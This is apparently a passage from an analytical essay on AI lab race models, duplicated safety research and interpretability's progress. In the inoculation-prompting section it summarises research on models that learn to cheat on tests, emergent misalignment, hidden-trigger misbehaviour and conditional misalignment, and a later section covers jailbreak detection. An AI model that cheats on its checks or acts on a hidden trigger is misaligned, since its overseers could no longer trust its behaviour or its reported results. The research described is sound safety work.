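Delaney and colleagues nevertheless left values out of their analysis. They thought it was unclear how a wish to reduce risk would affect which research a company chose, and that companies might become more profit-driven as AI became more valuable. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* update gives a reason not to rely on good intentions. It cites a study that found companies had kept their voluntary commitments inconsistently, doing best on measures such as watermarking AI-generated content and worst on protecting their models from theft. However, the study did not examine which research companies chose.

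Labs did more interpretability and model organisms research than profit alone would suggest, which is probably the best evidence that values influence what labs study. But values don't necessarily lead researchers to neglected problems. If people at every lab find the same questions interesting, they may all work on them even when there is no money to be made. Researchers who only want a problem solved can leave a crowded one to a rival and work on something else, but those who want credit for the solution have as much reason to join the race as a firm that wants the profit.

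## How the race for capability changes spending on safety

A lab can't use the same researchers and chips for safety work and for making its AI systems more capable, so if several labs are racing to build the most capable system, a lab that works on safety may lose the lead. Economists have modeled this race mainly to find out how much danger it adds. Their models also show how competition changes what labs spend on safety, but they include little about how labs acquire safety knowledge.

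### When safety costs speed

Later models often start from *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In its model, each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its performance is c − s, and the team with the best performance wins. The winner's system then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

Suppose one team has a capability of 0.9 and chooses a safety level of 0.5, so its performance is 0.4. A second team has a capability of only 0.7, but it can win by cutting its safety to 0.2, which raises its performance to 0.5. The chance of disaster is then 80%, compared with 50% if the first team had won.

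Armstrong and his co-authors found that bitter rivals take more risk when they know one another's capabilities. In a preliminary draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) showed that this result depends on the assumption that even the smallest lead guarantees a win. If luck also matters, it is often safer for teams to know one another's capabilities, because teams that learn they are far apart compete less. The draft also considers the case where the losers' safety affects the risk of disaster. Each team can then free-ride on the others' safety efforts, which raises the risk.

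### More firms sharing the same resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines what happens when more firms split a fixed pool of resources. The firms are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks, and each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. *Existential Risk and the AGI Race* (Dziuda and Bueno de Mesquita, 2026) is a seminar summary of an earlier version, in which the chance of catastrophe depends on how the first firm to finish divided its resources. A catastrophe harms every firm, but if there is none, the winner takes a prize.

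When a firm has more rivals, going slightly faster is less likely to change who wins, so it has less reason to hurry. But it also has less reason to spend on safety, because its own carelessness hurts it only if it finishes first, which becomes less likely. Each firm goes slower than it would with fewer rivals, but its resources shrink proportionally more, so it spends a larger share of them on speed. The industry as a whole moves resources from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

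A made-up example, simpler than the paper's model, shows the effect. The prize is $100 billion, and a catastrophe costs each firm $100 billion. A firm's chance of finishing first is proportional to what it spends on speed. If it finishes first, the chance of catastrophe equals the share of its resources spent on speed. When each of N firms makes its best choice given what the others do, each spends a share (N − 1) / (3N − 1) of its resources on speed.

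| Firms | Share spent on speed, and chance of catastrophe | Each firm's expected payoff ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 20 |
| 3 | 25% | 0 |
| 4 | 27% | −9 |
| 5 | 29% | −14 |

With more than three firms, every firm expects to lose from the race, but none gains by leaving. If one of four firms stopped, its expected loss would grow from $9 billion to $27 billion, because it would still suffer from a catastrophe but could no longer win the prize. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found a critical market size of this kind in their own model. Dziuda gave the same explanation in a 2026 article from UChicago Harris, the authors' university. The article suggests that this may be why some AI executives ask for regulation while investing billions.

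In the paper's model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk changes sign at the critical size. When there are few firms, extra resources can make the race safer because the firms also spend more on safety.

The main result depends on labs sharing a fixed pool of resources, but a new AI lab that raises its own money and buys its own chips adds to the industry's resources. Nobody knows the critical size for real labs, since it depends on what they expect to win and how much harm they fear.

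### An example with three labs

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies a race through a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab devotes 5% of its computing power to safety research, chooses how much to devote to capability research, and uses the rest to serve customers.

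Safety knowledge grows with time. At the 5% rate, a year of learning cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would otherwise be. A slower lab therefore knows more about safety when it reaches each stage, but it spends longer exposed to the dangers of the models it already has.

A catastrophe at any lab wipes out every lab's future profits. If no catastrophe occurs, one lab wins a commercial prize. Arriving early improves a lab's chances of winning, and a one-year lead multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5.

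Gan calculated how much one more month of delay must reduce the total hazard, which is the monthly danger added up over the whole period, before a lab will accept it:

common rule for all labs: r = 0.25%

racing lab: Nr + κ(N − 1)π = 8.3%

Here r is the monthly discount rate, N is the number of labs (three), κ = 0.075 is the advantage of arriving a month earlier, and π = 0.5 is the prize's share of the industry's final value. Under a common rule, all labs slow down together, so no lab loses ground and delay only postpones the profits. A racing lab counts only a third of the hazard its own speed adds, which triples the reduction it requires to 0.75%. The other 7.5 percentage points come from business stealing, because a lab that delays loses part of its chance at the prize to its rivals.

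| | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Three labs, prize doesn't depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |

The first row consists of assumptions. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set κ so that racing labs would choose to spend 50%. The other rows follow from the model. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% rather than 75%, a common rule lowers it by 21 percentage points rather than 69. If it is below about 12%, no value of κ makes labs race as fast as the scenario assumes.

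The 69-month figure also depends on safety knowledge growing while labs wait. If it didn't grow, neither racing labs nor labs under a common rule would slow down in Gan's model. The common rule is best only for the labs' profits, since the calculation leaves out customers' gains and the public's losses.

Gan found that if every lab published its capability findings immediately, labs would voluntarily slow to the pace a common rule would set. None could get ahead, because all would be working from the same frontier. A lab that sped up would advance everyone a little. Its own gain from arriving earlier would shrink in the same proportion as the hazard it added, so it would weigh the two as someone setting a common rule would. In practice, the race would not disappear completely, because labs publish with delays and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

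### When rivals can hold back

The labs in Gan's model each choose one pace and keep to it. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms watch each other and can change speed at any time, from zero (a pause) to one (full speed). A safety threshold, which might represent the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the leader passes it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible, and it may become more likely the further the leader goes beyond the threshold.

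A firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at a smaller rate β. If both firms slow down to follow the threshold, each loses some growth of its own but suffers less from its rival, so the cost of restraint depends on α − β. If only one slows down, the cost depends on the whole of α. With h for the yearly chance of disaster above the threshold, adjusted for any rise in risk during a race, this gives three cases:

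- **h below (1 − g)(α − β):** the firms race, and permanent restraint is not an equilibrium.
- **h between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α:** racing and mutual restraint are both equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other.
- **h above (1 − g)α:** mutual restraint is an equilibrium, but racing at full speed whatever happens is not.

Both limits fall as g rises, because following a faster-moving threshold means giving up less growth. Suppose α is 0.4, β is 0.3, and the chance of disaster above the threshold is a constant 4% a year.

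| Speed of safety progress (g) | Lower limit | Upper limit | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 20% | Racing |
| 0.8 | 2% | 8% | Racing or restraint |
| 0.95 | 0.5% | 2% | Restraint |

These numbers are made up, and Fudenberg and Koh didn't fit their model to real firms, so their result is only qualitative. If the danger starts near zero at the threshold and rises gradually, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can advance capability. Restraint is also harder to sustain when firms can hide new models for a long time before releasing them, because a firm that starts racing can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

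### Whether better safety makes labs race faster

Faster safety progress encourages restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but it makes labs race faster in Gan's. If every lab had to devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%, the racing labs in Gan's model would raise the share they use for capability research from 50% to 75%, the most they could. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, but it would fall to 4% if a common rule also limited their speed. Gan therefore expects the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed, to leave the race as fast as before.

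Risk compensation means taking more risk because an activity has become safer. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* discusses it using a 2022 model by Robert Trager and colleagues. In the model, a safety breakthrough reaches every lab, and the labs use it to build more capable and riskier systems. Competition can cancel the entire safety benefit unless the labs were already working at the highest performance they could reach.

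The difference seems to come from what each model assumes safety knowledge does. In Gan's model, more knowledge makes any given speed less dangerous, so a lab has less to fear from going faster. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, more knowledge raises the highest safe speed, so a firm gives up less by staying safe. A method that makes cheating rarer is probably more like the first case. A reliable test for whether a model is safe to release might be more like the second, provided labs could see whether their rivals had passed it.

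### An experiment on falling behind

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports how people behave in a simple two-player race. Every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one.

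A winner who had made unsafe choices could lose everything. The chance of this was the share of the player's choices that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 60% group, a winner who had chosen unsafe development half the time therefore had a 30% chance of losing everything.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two predictions, and neither held. Players made about as many unsafe choices with a maximum of 90% as with 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. The findings about the race itself come from a later, exploratory analysis of 2,888 choices by 338 people. In the fullest version of that analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just made one.

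The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safe development, each step of lead lowered a player's odds of an unsafe choice by about 26%. This estimate was barely statistically significant, and it wasn't significant when the analysis left out the player's first move. After a player's own unsafe choice, the estimate was reversed, and being ahead was associated with more unsafe choices.

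In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the game in races of two to five players. Adding competitors had no consistent effect, and some models that could state the rules couldn't keep track of the score.

The experiment gives more support to the idea that rivals copy each other's risk-taking than to the idea that danger itself restrains them. But a careless winner in the experiment lost only its own earnings, whereas in the economists' models a disaster harms everyone. The players also had no way to gain or share knowledge about safety.

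### One discovery can help everyone, and one careless lab can undo it

In *Why Cooperate?*, the economist Scott Barrett sorted global public goods by whose effort determines the outcome. A best-shot good, such as deflecting an asteroid, needs only one success, while a weakest-link good, such as eradicating a disease, depends on whoever does least. AI Impacts (2016), a research group's blog, applied these categories to advanced AI built by governments. It classed the technical problem of making AI safe as a best-shot good, and avoiding a dangerous race as a matter of mutual restraint, like not using nuclear weapons.

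Using a safety method can be a weakest-link good even if finding it is a best-shot good. In the earlier example of unrelated approaches, three teams with a 30% chance each had a 66% chance that at least one would solve the problem. Suppose the teams belong to three labs, and the solution is a method that prevents a disaster only if all three labs apply it properly. If each lab independently has a 90% chance of doing so, the chance that all three do is 73%, and the chance of preventing the disaster is 66% × 73%, or 48%.

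A fourth team with the same chance of finding the method raises this to 55% if it belongs to an outside research group, but only to 50% if it belongs to a new lab that trains its own powerful models, because that lab might also be careless. Raising each of the original three labs' reliability from 90% to 97% would achieve 60% with no extra research.

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, modelled a race in which the least careful developer determines the risk for all. Each developer chooses how tightly to restrict its technology, and looser restrictions improve its chance of winning. All developers end up equally careless, and how careless they are depends on the one that values winning most. A developer gains nothing by being stricter than the rest, since that lowers its chance of winning without reducing the danger.

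In Polborn's earlier model, two developers are more careless than one, but adding more makes everyone more careful if they value winning much less than they fear a catastrophe. Polborn later found the opposite with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda. In the earlier model, a developer that loosens its restrictions beyond everyone else's raises the danger whether or not it wins, so more rivals reduce what it gains from being careless without reducing the harm it fears. In the later model, a developer's carelessness matters only if it finishes first. Whether another lab makes the race more dangerous may therefore depend on whether a losing lab's system can cause a disaster.

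### What the models leave out

None of these models includes labs that repeat one another's safety research. In most of them, each lab does its own safety work, though in a few, safety comes from outside the labs.

| Model | Where safety comes from |
|---|---|
| Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman | Each team gives up some performance |
| Emery and colleagues | The same, but the losers' safety can also count |
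| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Each firm spends part of its own resources |
| Gan | Each lab learns at a rate set by a fixed share of computing power |
| Polborn | Each developer restricts its own technology, at no direct cost |
| Fudenberg and Koh | The threshold rises by itself |
| Modeling Cooperation | A breakthrough reaches every lab, and nobody in the model has to produce it |

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, likewise assume that each developer splits its own spending between safety and performance. This assumption is reasonable for the cost of testing one's own system or delaying a release. It fits research less well, because a lab can use a method that another lab paid for.

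The earlier example with a $100 billion prize shows how much overlap in safety research could matter. If the industry has 100 units of resources, each of three firms has about 33 and spends 8 on speed and 25 on safety, and the chance of catastrophe is 25%. If the firms shared their safety findings and none of the findings overlapped, each firm could apply 75 units of safety work to its system, and the chance would fall to 10% at the same speed. If all three had found the same things, sharing would add nothing and the chance would stay at 25%. The original model treats these cases the same because it includes only what each firm spends.

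But if each firm could rely on the others' safety work, it would do less of its own and spend 45% of its resources on speed instead of 25%. The chance of catastrophe would then be about 22%, so the extra speed would cancel most of the benefit of sharing.

The gain appears larger under Gan's figures. Suppose sharing made each lab learn about safety twice as fast, because each of its two rivals contributed half as much new knowledge as its own research. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% without sharing to 32% if the labs kept their old pace, or to 44% after they sped up. These estimates apply Gan's calculation for more productive safety research to a case Gan didn't consider, and they depend on all the scenario's assumptions.

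In Fudenberg and Koh's model, duplication would make the threshold rise more slowly. If three labs' safety teams could raise it at a speed of 0.8 by working on different problems, but reach only 0.5 because they repeat one another's work, mutual restraint becomes impossible in the example with a 4% risk. But the model doesn't explain why a firm would pay to raise a threshold that protects its rival just as much, instead of free-riding.

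## Teams that reached the same safety result, and what each one added

Nobody has measured how much of the labs' safety research overlaps. In a few cases, though, several teams have published nearly the same result within weeks of one another, and their papers show much of who influenced whom. In these cases, we can ask how much later the result would have arrived without one of the teams. The answer depends partly on how often separate teams make the same discovery.

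### How often a discovery has more than one discoverer

In 1961, the sociologist Robert Merton proposed that every scientific discovery is in principle a multiple, meaning that several people would make it if they had no news of each other. For example, the physicist Henry Cavendish left many results unpublished when he died, and other scientists later rediscovered them, according to *Classics in Historiography of Science*, a University of Turku blog post. Merton's follow-up paper, *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, adds that a discovery becomes almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough researchers are paying attention to the problem.

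Merton had collected 264 multiples. A later list by the psychologist Dean Simonton has 1,434 and took a decade of searching by hand, according to *Is Science Inevitable?* (2025). INSEAD Knowledge reported that critics of a 1922 list complained it was vague about what makes two discoveries the same. Such lists also can't show how common multiples are, because they leave out discoveries that nobody duplicated.

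Studies that count both single and duplicate discoveries find few duplicates. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several of these studies. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said somebody had already beaten them to the result of their current project, which suggests that this happens to about 2.5% of projects before they finish. An early version of Hill and Stein's study found duplicate discoveries for 2.9% of proteins. Formal disputes over who invented something first affected only about 0.02% of American patents.

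Clancy then considers what happens if a researcher abandons a project. If others have a 2% to 3% chance of publishing the same result each year, then more likely than not, nobody will have published it after 20 years. At 10% a year, the chance that nobody has falls to 12%. The yearly chance is probably nearer to 10% for important problems, because they attract more people. In the Protein Data Bank, the most popular group of proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. So Merton may be right about results that many people want, even though few people are looking for most results.

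It is harder to tell whether apparent twins are independent. Bikard (2020), in *Idea twins*, lists simultaneous discoveries automatically by finding papers that others repeatedly cite side by side, as if for the same finding. *Is Science Inevitable?* uses a citation measure called the disruption index and concludes that breakthroughs come in multiples. But Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, found that this index gives conflicting ratings to simultaneous discoveries, and they proposed a different measure. All of these methods identify papers that later researchers use in similar ways, so they can't detect whether one team had read the other's draft.

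### Sparse autoencoders

A single neuron in a language model may respond to academic citations, English dialogue and Korean text, so describing what each neuron does explains little. Anthropic's 2022 paper *Toy Models of Superposition* suggested that this happens because a network represents more features in a layer than the layer has neurons. One remedy it proposed was dictionary learning, a family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders.

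In *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge (2022) tested a sparse autoencoder at the company Conjecture. They created artificial data from features they had chosen and found that a very simple autoencoder recovered those features. Their results on a real language model were less clear. They published this unpolished interim report so that others could build on it immediately, and later wrote in *A small update to the sparse coding interim research report* that they had had little time to continue.

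Later papers give different dates for the report. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), which raised doubts about the method, gives 2022, while others give 2023. The earlier date fits better because Sharkey and colleagues' *Minor sparse coding update* describes follow-up work done mainly in January and February 2023.

In September 2023, Hoagy Cunningham, Aidan Ewart and colleagues showed in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* that the method works on real language models. On 4 October, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic reported much the same in *Towards Monosemanticity*. Both teams found that the features were easier to interpret than neurons.

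| | Cunningham and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | Two public models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters | One small model with a single layer |
| Part of the model | Mainly the residual stream, which carries information between layers | The layer's neurons |
| Data points used to train an autoencoder | 5 to 50 million | 8 billion |

The teams worked separately on an idea they had not reached independently. Trenton Bricken had commented on the interim report, and Lee Sharkey, who led that report, co-wrote the September paper. Adam Jermyn, a core contributor to Anthropic's paper, gave feedback on an earlier version of the September paper. Bricken and colleagues call the other team's work a parallel investigation, and they credit Sharkey's group with focusing on sparse autoencoders when Anthropic was exploring them as one of several approaches.

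Each team showed something the other had not. Cunningham and colleagues used models with many layers and showed that editing a few features could change how a model completed a sentence about who gave a snack to whom. But when they applied the method to neurons, many of the features never became active. Bricken and colleagues reduced this problem by periodically resetting inactive features during training. Their work was limited to a single-layer model, and they cited the other team's results as a sign that the method might work on larger ones.

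If one of the two teams had not done the work, the basic finding might have arrived only weeks later, but that team's half of the evidence would have taken longer.

### The same method on the largest models

Three companies then extended the method within a few months. Google DeepMind's *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (April 2024) addressed shrinkage, the tendency of earlier autoencoders to underestimate how strongly a feature is active. Neel Nanda, one of its authors, had replicated Anthropic's single-layer result the year before.

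*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 21 May 2024) described autoencoders with up to 34 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models. Some features were related to deception or to security flaws in code. About 65% of the features in the largest autoencoder were never active in a large sample of text. Hoagy Cunningham was by then one of Anthropic's authors.

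On 6 June, OpenAI announced an autoencoder with 16 million features for GPT-4. Willison called it a similar result in his post *Extracting Concepts from GPT-4*. OpenAI's own *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* describes new ways to measure feature quality and a training method that improves more with scale than earlier ones. The accompanying paper, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), used Google DeepMind's April design as one of its baselines, so OpenAI was building on a rival's work as well as repeating it.

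OpenAI announced its result sixteen days after Anthropic, so it had almost certainly done most of its work before it saw Anthropic's. Both companies tested how the results improve with more computing power, and they could have shared much of that work. But some repetition was unavoidable, because an autoencoder trained on Claude doesn't fit GPT-4, and neither company lets outsiders examine the inside of its model. In August, Google DeepMind released *Gemma Scope* (2024), a set of autoencoders for its open Gemma 2 models, so that others wouldn't have to train their own for those models.

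### Inoculation prompting

Two papers from October 2025 propose the same remedy, which both call inoculation prompting, for models that learn bad behaviour from their training data. If the data consists of programs that cheat on their tests, for example, researchers add an instruction to cheat to each training example. The model can then match the data with less change to its general behaviour, and it cheats less once the instruction is removed.

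Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), whose papers are both titled *Inoculation Prompting*, explained the overlap between their papers in a joint post of the same name. The two groups had learned of each other too late for a merger to make sense, so they agreed to use the name Tan's group had proposed and coordinated the release.

The two groups had some contact, however, as Tan and colleagues thank Samuel Marks, an author of the other paper, for feedback. Both groups also knew of an earlier study of emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow bad habit starts to misbehave more generally. In that study, which Daniel Tan co-wrote, training on insecure code did not have this effect when the prompts asked for insecure code for educational purposes.

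The papers share a central finding and an explanation for it, but they tested the method on different problems:

| | Tan and colleagues | Wichers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main models | GPT-4.1, with some tests on open models | Smaller open models |
| Behaviour to prevent | Emergent misalignment, and misbehaviour set off by a hidden trigger | Cheating on tests, relying on a misleading cue, agreeing with wrong answers, abusive replies |
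| Main addition | One general instruction works for three different datasets | The model keeps most of the useful skills, and there is a rule for choosing the instruction |

The rule is to choose the instruction that most strongly provokes the bad behaviour before training. In four of five cases, the correlation between how strongly an instruction provoked the behaviour and how well it prevented it was between 0.57 and 0.90. The rule failed in the fifth, probably because the model had not yet learned to follow instructions.

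The groups also got conflicting results. In one of Tan and colleagues' experiments, half of the training examples were harmless, and an instruction that described only the bad half worked much less well. Wichers and colleagues trained on an even mix of honest and cheating programs with an instruction to cheat, and the instruction worked. When the groups compared these results in the comments on their joint post, Nevan Wichers suggested a follow-up experiment. If only one paper had existed, readers might have taken its result for a general rule.

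Two related methods appeared the same year. Ariana Azarbal and colleagues applied the idea to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores. Several of them, including Wichers, also worked on one of the October papers, so their paper isn't an independent third discovery. Runjin Chen and colleagues had earlier described preventative steering, which pushes a model's internal activity towards the unwanted trait during training. Wichers and colleagues consider this a variant of inoculation prompting that acts on the model's internals instead of its instructions.

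The October papers agreed, but how well the method works remained unsettled. Tan and colleagues had warned that some prompts could still trigger the bad behaviour. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) then found that GPT-4.1 models trained this way could misbehave under several system prompts, including a benign one.

### How much credit each team deserves

The race model gives a simple estimate of one team's contribution. With n equal teams, the expected wait is 1/(nh) years, and without one of them it is 1/((n − 1)h), so removing a team delays the result by

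delay = 1 / (n(n − 1)h)

The table uses h = 0.25 and compares the delay with an equal share of the credit. The last two columns show how much of the result's expected value would be lost without one team. Both use a 5% discount rate, the first with no deadline and the second with the earlier deadline that closes at a rate of 0.5 a year.

| Teams | Delay without one team (months) | Equal share of credit | Value lost, no deadline | Value lost, with deadline |
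|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24 | 50% | 8.3% | 34% |
| 3 | 8 | 33% | 3.0% | 17% |
| 4 | 4 | 25% | 1.6% | 11% |
| 6 | 1.6 | 17% | 0.6% | 5% |

Going from three teams to six halves each team's equal share of the value, but it cuts the delay that losing one team would cause to a fifth of what it was. With three teams and no deadline, an equal share is 11 times as large as the value that would be lost without one of them, but a deadline reduces that ratio to about two.

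Equal shares add up to 100%, so they are a reasonable way to divide praise among teams that worked equally hard. The losses in the table don't add up to 100%, because most of the value would survive if any one team left. But a funder deciding whether to keep paying a third team should look at the loss, because the grant may bring the discovery forward by eight months rather than pay for a third of it.

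The estimate changes once a team has won. Past effort doesn't count in this model, so the two losers of a three-team race would still need another 24 months on average. The winner can claim to have saved all of that time, and the losers can claim none of it. But each team had a one-in-three chance of winning, so its average contribution is still eight months. A funder that wants to reward good decisions rather than luck should credit each team with eight months.

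The formula counts only the date of the first success, so Bricken and colleagues would get no credit for making the method work on neurons, and the inoculation groups would get none for finding that they disagreed about mixed data.

### When rivals respond

The formula also assumes that the other teams carry on as before. Suppose one of three teams leaves, so that the expected wait would rise from 16 months to 24 if nobody reacted. Other reactions lead to very different delays:

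| Reaction to the departure | New expected wait (months) | Delay (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Both remaining teams carry on as before | 24 | 8 |
| Both speed up, to h = 0.3 | 20 | 4 |
| Both slow down, to h = 0.2 | 30 | 14 |
| One of them also gives up | 48 | 32 |
| An equally good team takes the empty place | 16 | 0 |

Theory doesn't settle which reaction is most likely. In the earlier examples, when the number of firms falls from three to two, each remaining firm spends more in Loury's model but less per year in Lee and Wilde's. A remaining team might also take the departure as a sign that the problem is hopeless. The drug firms that Cockburn and Henderson studied barely adjusted their budgets in response to their rivals' spending, which favours the first row. There seems to be no direct evidence about safety teams.

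If a team leaves a problem and another team takes its place, the departing team was adding nothing to that problem. But the replacement may slow progress on the problem it left. In the earlier example, where each result is worth $1 billion, the third team on a problem adds $28 million and the first team on an untouched problem adds $833 million. A third team whose presence persuades a rival to choose an untouched problem could therefore be worth far more than the formula's $28 million. A famous lab might have the opposite effect if its arrival convinces others to join a crowded problem.

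### Why the gap between two papers is a poor measure

If the losing teams kept working as though nobody had won, the gap between the first discovery and the second would equal the time the winner saved. In the safety cases, the gap was less than five weeks for the 2023 autoencoder papers, 16 days for Claude and GPT-4, and zero for inoculation prompting. Taken literally, these gaps would mean that the earlier teams hardly mattered.

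But publication dates depend on what rivals do. Suppose one lab publishes a method for stopping models from cheating in March, and a rival publishes the same method in May. The two-month gap could be misleading for several reasons:

- **The rival hurried.** Without competition it would have published in August, so the March paper saved five months.
- **The rival borrowed.** It was stuck until it saw the other lab's draft, and might have needed another year.
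- **The rival published only because the other lab did.** It had the result in an internal document and saw no reason to write it up. Without the March paper, the public might never have seen the method.
- **The rival waited.** It had the result in March too, but spent two months adding experiments so that its paper would look new. The March paper saved almost no time.

The first three make the gap too short and the last makes it too long, so collecting more gaps wouldn't necessarily average out the errors. In the inoculation case, the gap reflects only an agreement between the groups.

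Measuring only the time between two finished papers also gives too little credit to a group that helped both teams by publishing early. The interim report on sparse autoencoders came before both 2023 papers and influenced them, so without it both might have come later. Anthropic might have turned to the method anyway after its other approaches disappointed, but the papers don't indicate how long that would have taken.

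### Projects that nobody sees

Most duplicated work probably never becomes a second paper. Clancy points out that the people best able to rediscover a result tend to hear about it and stop looking. Michaël Bikard makes the related point in London Business School's *What makes your ideas succeed?* that we can observe the opportunities people took but not the ones they missed.

Suppose three teams work on each of 100 problems, and each team has a discovery rate of 0.25 per year. After the first team publishes, the other two continue for three months, then give up if neither has succeeded. The chance that at least one of them succeeds in that time is 1 − e^(−0.125), or about 12%. Somebody studying the published papers would find duplicates for only about 12 of the 100 problems and conclude that duplication was rare, even though three teams had worked on every problem.

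Among the 12 visible cases, the second discovery would come an average of about a month and a half after the first, but if the losing teams had never given up, the average gap across all 100 problems would have been 24 months. A researcher who looked only at the visible cases could therefore underestimate both how many teams had been duplicating work and how much time each winner had saved.

The low rates in Clancy's review have the same problem. They may accurately count duplicates that reached an advanced stage, but they miss teams that quit early. The protein figures are less affected than most, because the archive keeps structures hidden for months, so rivals may finish before they know they have lost.

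To measure duplication in safety research, we would need to know when each lab started a project, how many people worked on it, and what they did after a rival published. That would take internal records like the ones Cockburn and Henderson had for drug firms. Such records would also include failures, which teams can duplicate too. Bricken and colleagues published one of their failures, explaining why their long effort to train models whose neurons would be easy to interpret from the start hadn't worked. If they had kept this to themselves, another lab could have spent just as long on the same project.

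## Whether easy results are running out in alignment subfields

A failed project can mean that a subfield has run out of easy results, or only that the project used the wrong method. A funder who confuses the two may add people to an exhausted subfield or abandon a promising one. No one seems to have measured research productivity in any part of AI safety, so the evidence has to come from the histories of particular subfields.

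### Signs that a field is running out

When a field is running out of easy results, each new result takes more work than earlier ones of equal importance. Papers report smaller gains, projects last longer, and eventually researchers leave. But each of these signs can have another cause. If the field has grown, congestion may explain the extra work per result. Gains also shrink as scores on a test approach 100%. Projects may last longer because researchers have chosen harder problems, and researchers may leave because they find another field more interesting.

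The importance of different results is also hard to compare. Suppose one paper cuts a model's cheating rate from 40% to 20%, and the next cuts it from 20% to 10% with twice the work. If every act of cheating does the same harm, the later paper achieved half as much. But if a lab won't release the model until the rate is below 12%, the later paper may be more valuable.

A field can also slow down because its method doesn't suit the question. The table shows how one might tell the three explanations apart.

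| Explanation | If half the researchers leave | If someone tries a different method on the same question |
|---|---|---|
| Congestion | Those who stay each produce more | Progress is quick until others crowd in |
| Fishing out | Those who stay produce no more than before | Progress is still slow |
| Wrong method | Those who stay produce no more than before | Progress is quick |

Quick progress with a new method doesn't prove that the old one was a mistake, because the new method may depend on tools that didn't exist before. In that case, it has made new results reachable. Judging whether the old method was a mistake therefore requires knowing whether anyone could have used the new one earlier.

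### Interpretability after sparse autoencoders

Interpretability is a good test case because it grew quickly and then publicly changed direction. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Google DeepMind's Neel Nanda about mechanistic interpretability, says the field went from a handful of researchers to hundreds in about five years.

Much of that growth followed from a decision to study the features that sparse autoencoders find instead of studying individual neurons, which often seemed to respond to unrelated things. In 2023, Anthropic cited an image-model neuron that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

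After early successes with autoencoders, researchers judged new ones largely by how accurately they could reconstruct a model's internal activity from a few features. New designs kept improving on this measure, but their practical uses were less clear.

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a practical test of two ways to detect harmful requests, including ones disguised with a jailbreak, a trick for getting a model to comply. One used autoencoder features, and the other used a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity directly. The researchers trained both on about 4,000 examples, then tested them on different datasets with unfamiliar jailbreaks and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as an instruction to put a dangerous question in capital letters.

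The linear probe was nearly perfect even on the unfamiliar examples. A classifier that used only one autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training examples. One that used about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar examples. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The features did help the team notice that its data was flawed because harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting.

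Smith and colleagues said that this result alone would not have changed their plans, but other groups had reported similarly disappointing results. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* found that autoencoder features did not consistently beat simpler methods and warned that the reconstruction score might be a poor guide to usefulness. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* later tested four leading designs on artificial data with known features. Three of them accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but found only 7% to 9% of the true features.

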